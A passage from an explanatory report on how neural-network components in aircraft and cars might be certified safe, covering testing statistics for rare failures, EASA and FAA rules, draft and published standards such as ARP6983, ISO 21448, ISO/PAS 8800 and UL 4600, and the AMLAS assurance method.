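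Dividing the data into situations does not remove all the dependence between results. CUBICS treats the results within a situation as interchangeable trials with a constant error rate, but Herd and colleagues note that failures may still cluster, for example around people in dark clothing at night. Finer divisions help only while each situation has enough data. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, many with few or no examples.

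CUBICS has so far produced estimates only for single components, not for whole vehicles.

### Objectives near one in a billion

The braking system has a lenient objective because the pilots are the main safeguard. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. The number of tests needed then depends on the method. If no failures occur, it grows in proportion to how rare the failure must be. With Hoeffding's inequality and a tolerance as small as the objective, it grows with the square:

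| Highest acceptable failure probability | Independent trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Samples under Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 46 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.8 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.8 billion billion |

If each trial lasts an hour, 3 billion trials would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. If a single failure occurred, about 4.7 billion trials would be needed. Herd's group also considers it impractical to show that catastrophic failures are rare by accumulating mileage.

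Under Pai's independence assumption, with the same 12 images and threshold of six, an objective of one in a billion would lower the allowed miss rate only from 12.4% to about 2%. Developers could test that rate with a modest number of images, but the test would provide no evidence that misses are independent, and almost all the claimed safety would come from that assumption. To guarantee the objective without it, the miss rate could be at most about 6 in 10 billion images.

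Levy and Perl propose having an authority set the acceptable failure probability and using a statistical tool called RoMA to check whether a network meets it. RoMA randomly alters an input many times and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these values to calculate the probability of an error.

On small ACAS Xu networks, the results were within 1% of exact calculations. That accuracy would not be enough to confirm a probability of one in a billion, which depends on the extreme tail of the fitted distribution, where a slight mismatch could change the estimate by a large factor. RoMA's extension to whole categories of input bounds its error with Hoeffding's inequality, so a very small tolerance would again require an enormous sample. The random alterations also do not represent fog, glare or an obstructed sign unless the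 tester includes them.

Redundant systems reduce the reliability that each component needs. If an accident requires two systems to fail, and they fail independently, each could fail about 3 times in 100,000 hours and the pair would meet an objective of one failure in a billion hours. Showing that each system meets its own rate would take about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if only 1% of one system's failures also disabled the other, the pair would fail about 300 times as often as the objective allows. Ruling this out by testing alone would again take billions of hours, so engineers need other evidence that the systems do not share a cause of failure, such as their use of sensors that work on different physical principles.

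## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

Aviation authorities have not settled what evidence could replace billions of hours of testing. European and US authorities are starting with networks whose failure would do limited harm.

Aviation rules assign each function a development assurance level from A to E. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function, but does not set a failure probability for it. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety.

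### Europe: a proposal and a concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules respond to the EU's AI Act, as EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation directors. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

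EASA's concept paper gives the technical detail. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). A proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The taxiing function Boeing tested, which pilots monitored constantly, would probably be Level 2. An aircraft that taxied with nobody on board would be Level 3, which the November proposal does not cover.

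*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that until the rules are final, EASA handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper. It also describes most of the objectives below. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes the one on completeness.

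| Subject | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance (LM-02, LM-05) | The network meets suitable metrics on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| Generalisation (LM-04) | There are "quantifiable generalization bounds" for its performance on new inputs |
| Robustness | It copes with noise, small input changes and adverse conditions |
| Completeness (DM-08, LM-16) | The data and the checks leave no gaps in the operational design domain |
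| Safety assessment | The evidence has "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" |

The objectives on performance, generalisation and robustness concern the network alone. A generalisation bound, for example, limits how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the test data. Pai's margin on the miss rate for no-entry signs is a bound of this kind, but it does not determine how the misses cluster.

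That leaves the safety assessment to make the connection to the aircraft. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?" An applicant could answer with a failure budget or a perception contract, but reporting only a good score on each network objective does not answer the question.

To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small cells, called hypercubes, and checking the data and the network's stability in each. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters, reaching 10 billion for ten parameters with ten ranges each. Even checking every cell covers only the parameters that engineers chose.

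Bezzecchi and his co-authors report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. A network does not get a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. If a safety assessment assigned TaxiNet level B because leaving the taxiway could be hazardous, EASA would not accept the network under this policy, regardless of the evidence supporting it.

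### A joint industry standard, still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which would allow applicants to meet the rules by following it.

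The standard is late. In 2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page listed a target date of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the target had moved to June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation authority, describes the committee's seventh draft of the standard. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Engineers must begin with a functional hazard assessment, which identifies what could happen if each function failed. They cannot use the standard if this assessment results in a level above C.

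The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one trained model. The Air Current describes it as a level between the system and its individual items. Engineers set the constituent's requirements at the system level, including those for performance and data quality. The development objectives are stricter when a failure would be more serious.

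This keeps the conventional order, in which requirements pass from the aircraft down to its parts, so the argument is only as sound as the performance threshold the engineers pass down. For the no-entry signs, both the limit set by Dmitriev's group and Pai's stricter one could fit this process, but by Pai's formula only the stricter one meets the safety objective.

### The United States: one project at a time

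The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on methods for individual projects first and plans to generalise from them later, an approach it set out in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training. These regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and engineers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level, whatever technology the equipment uses.

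The FAA, however, considers the guidance on how to show this for software and complex hardware inadequate for learned components. The usual method of tracing requirements fails because the lowest-level requirements are in effect the trained network itself, and nobody can trace thousands of weights to "stay on the taxiway". On its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning, the agency writes that safety assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

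An applicant therefore negotiates an issue paper, which records how one project will show compliance. The roadmap scheduled draft policy papers for the end of 2024 and position papers on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for general advisory circulars. It suggested that internationally agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

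The acceptable level of risk also depends on the aircraft. In the FAA's view, level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. A network that is acceptable on a small drone could therefore be unacceptable on an airliner.

Draft FAA guidance on cockpit controls gives an example of the gap between a component's score and the system's performance. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*, the FAA describes a speech system that recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands. These rates would match if each command had six words, every word had to be right, and errors were independent (0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65). The FAA considers the command rate more useful. It sets no minimum, but it would restrict systems with low success rates to less critical functions and require a manual alternative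 for every spoken command.

### What the FAA and EASA have approved

The clearest precedent is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

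Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. The approval covers a method of showing compliance, not a finished product.

The function is also technically easy to check, because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and engineers can compare the two outputs, as they can compare an ACAS Xu network with its lookup table. TaxiNet has no such reference. The altitude precedent is therefore weak evidence of how the FAA would judge a network that interprets images.

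Bezzecchi's group expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary lists its recent publications and research but no approved product, and describes AI for flight crews as something industry is exploring.

Researchers have gone somewhat further than regulators. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that neural networks, including one that classifies runway signs, can be compatible with conventional development processes up to level C. They conclude that standard verification and validation methods are not sufficient at higher levels.

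### What EASA and Collins concluded about proofs

EASA and Collins also examined whether proofs about networks could help applicants meet the learning objectives. The main example in their joint report, *ForMuLA* ("formal methods use for learning assurance", 2023), is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. The international verification competition now uses this network as a benchmark.

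The properties considered included stability and monotonicity. A stable network changes its estimate only slightly when the readings change slightly. Monotonicity means, for example, that if vibration increases as a bearing wears out, a higher vibration reading must not raise the estimate of remaining life when everything else stays the same. An engineer can justify this requirement from the physics of wear.

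The report concluded that formal methods could support several learning-assurance objectives, especially those on stability and robustness. It treated them as a supplement to testing, because the tools handle only some networks and engineers must first define precisely the property to be checked.

The example suits formal methods better than TaxiNet does. Its inputs are sensor readings with known meanings, and its estimate of remaining life does not affect what the sensors measure next. Even so, proving that the estimate falls as wear increases does not show that it is accurate enough to schedule maintenance safely.

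### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use several safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough for the situation.

ISO 21448 covers cases such as a detector missing a pedestrian because the sun is low. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition and the detector's weakness is a performance insufficiency. Engineers have to work out whether the two together could make the vehicle behave dangerously, so they consider the network's error in the context of the vehicle from the beginning.

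The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and provide evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. They choose an acceptance criterion for the vehicle and derive validation targets from it. For example, if the criterion were one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres, a possible target would be 30 million representative kilometres without a dangerous event, which would give 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

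ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, development errors or random hardware errors in an AI component. Engineers derive requirements for the component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then extend them to the data, design and tests. They also have to present an assurance argument and keep checking it once the vehicle is on the road. The specification does not set one acceptable error rate for all networks, so developers have to justify their own.

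UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument has to address, but it does not prescribe a design or a pass mark.

Developers also have to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose one claim is that the car never loses track of a pedestrian for more than half a second. The developer could count longer gaps in tracking during operation, and each one would be evidence against the claim even if no accident followed. The average detection rate would be a poor indicator because these gaps would hardly change it.

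### AMLAS: building the argument in six stages

None of these standards spells out a complete argument for a particular network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York offer a method for writing one in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the safety argument:

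1. **Scope.** Start from the system's safety requirements and decide which of them the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** Translate these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Train the network and justify the choices made along the way.
5. **Verification.** Check the network against its requirements, by testing on separate data, by formal proof or both.
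6. **Deployment.** Integrate the network into the system, test it there and plan how to detect and handle its errors.

Suppose a car must stop for anyone on a pedestrian crossing. In the scoping stage, engineers might task its detector with finding everyone on the crossing by the time the car is 50 metres away. In the requirements stage, they might require the detector to find a person in at least 95% of images, in any permitted lighting.

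The safety argument depends mostly on the step from "every person by 50 metres" to "95% of images". At 20 images per second, a 95% detection rate could mean one missed image every second, which tracking software can easily fill in, or it could mean that the detector misses 5% of people entirely. AMLAS requires engineers to justify this translation but does not give them a calculation for it. They could fill this gap with a perception contract or with the misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues.

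If engineers get the translation wrong, passing the later stages does not make the car safe. A verifier could prove that the network meets the robustness requirement, and tests on representative data could confirm the 95%, but the car could still be unsafe for the people it never detects.

### A failure rate, a process or a protective architecture?

The standards do not specify how the safety argument should account for a learned component. Pai and Levy and Perl want the component to have a numerical failure probability. Aircraft-level objectives are already numerical. A network also gets some inputs wrong even when its developers have made no mistake, and a safety argument without these errors would omit a known cause of failure. The main difficulty is the amount of testing needed for the most serious failures.

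SAE International and EUROCAE treat the deployed network more like conventional software. In their presentation, a trained model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and only the hardware has random failures. They reason that a fixed network does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input. This approach also keeps the existing system-level standards.

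Kyle Ford of Collins took a similar view at an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). He saw no need to "reinvent assurance" and argued for judging each function by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, not by whether it contains a neural network.

Conventional software checks, however, are much less useful for neural networks. One check measures how much of the code the tests have run, because untested code might contain an error. Bezzecchi and his co-authors point out that a single input can run all of a network's code, since every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. A test on one clear image taken at noon could therefore reach 100% coverage.

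The word "correct" also needs a definition. The same SAE and EUROCAE presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and acceptance of some error. By that definition, a network required to detect signs in 90% of images is correct even if it misses them in the other 10%. Somebody still has to show that the aircraft can tolerate those misses, which requires the failure rate that the process approach seemed to avoid.

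Another group would design the system architecture so that the network is not safety-critical. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told the same panel that learned components must operate within "guardrails" that detect faults and switch to a safe mode. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets follow the same principle, using a table to override every known error.

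In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup system in such designs is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. There is a good answer when the backup only has to stop the vehicle, but not when it would have to do the network's whole job.

The FAA, NASA and industry are also exploring a more general form of argument called the Overarching Properties. The applicant must establish intent (the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs), correctness (the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions) and innocuity (any part of the system that the specified behaviour doesn't require does no unacceptable harm). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI. Engineers can find and remove code that no requirement needs in ordinary software, but a network has no separate piece of code that produces its unwanted behaviour.

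*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies these properties to a learned function at level A, where EASA will not yet accept applications. It develops arguments for the safety of a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, using safety assessments at several levels and requirements meant to contain a network whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict. It concludes that the approach needs further work to be robust and practical across levels of criticality and autonomy.
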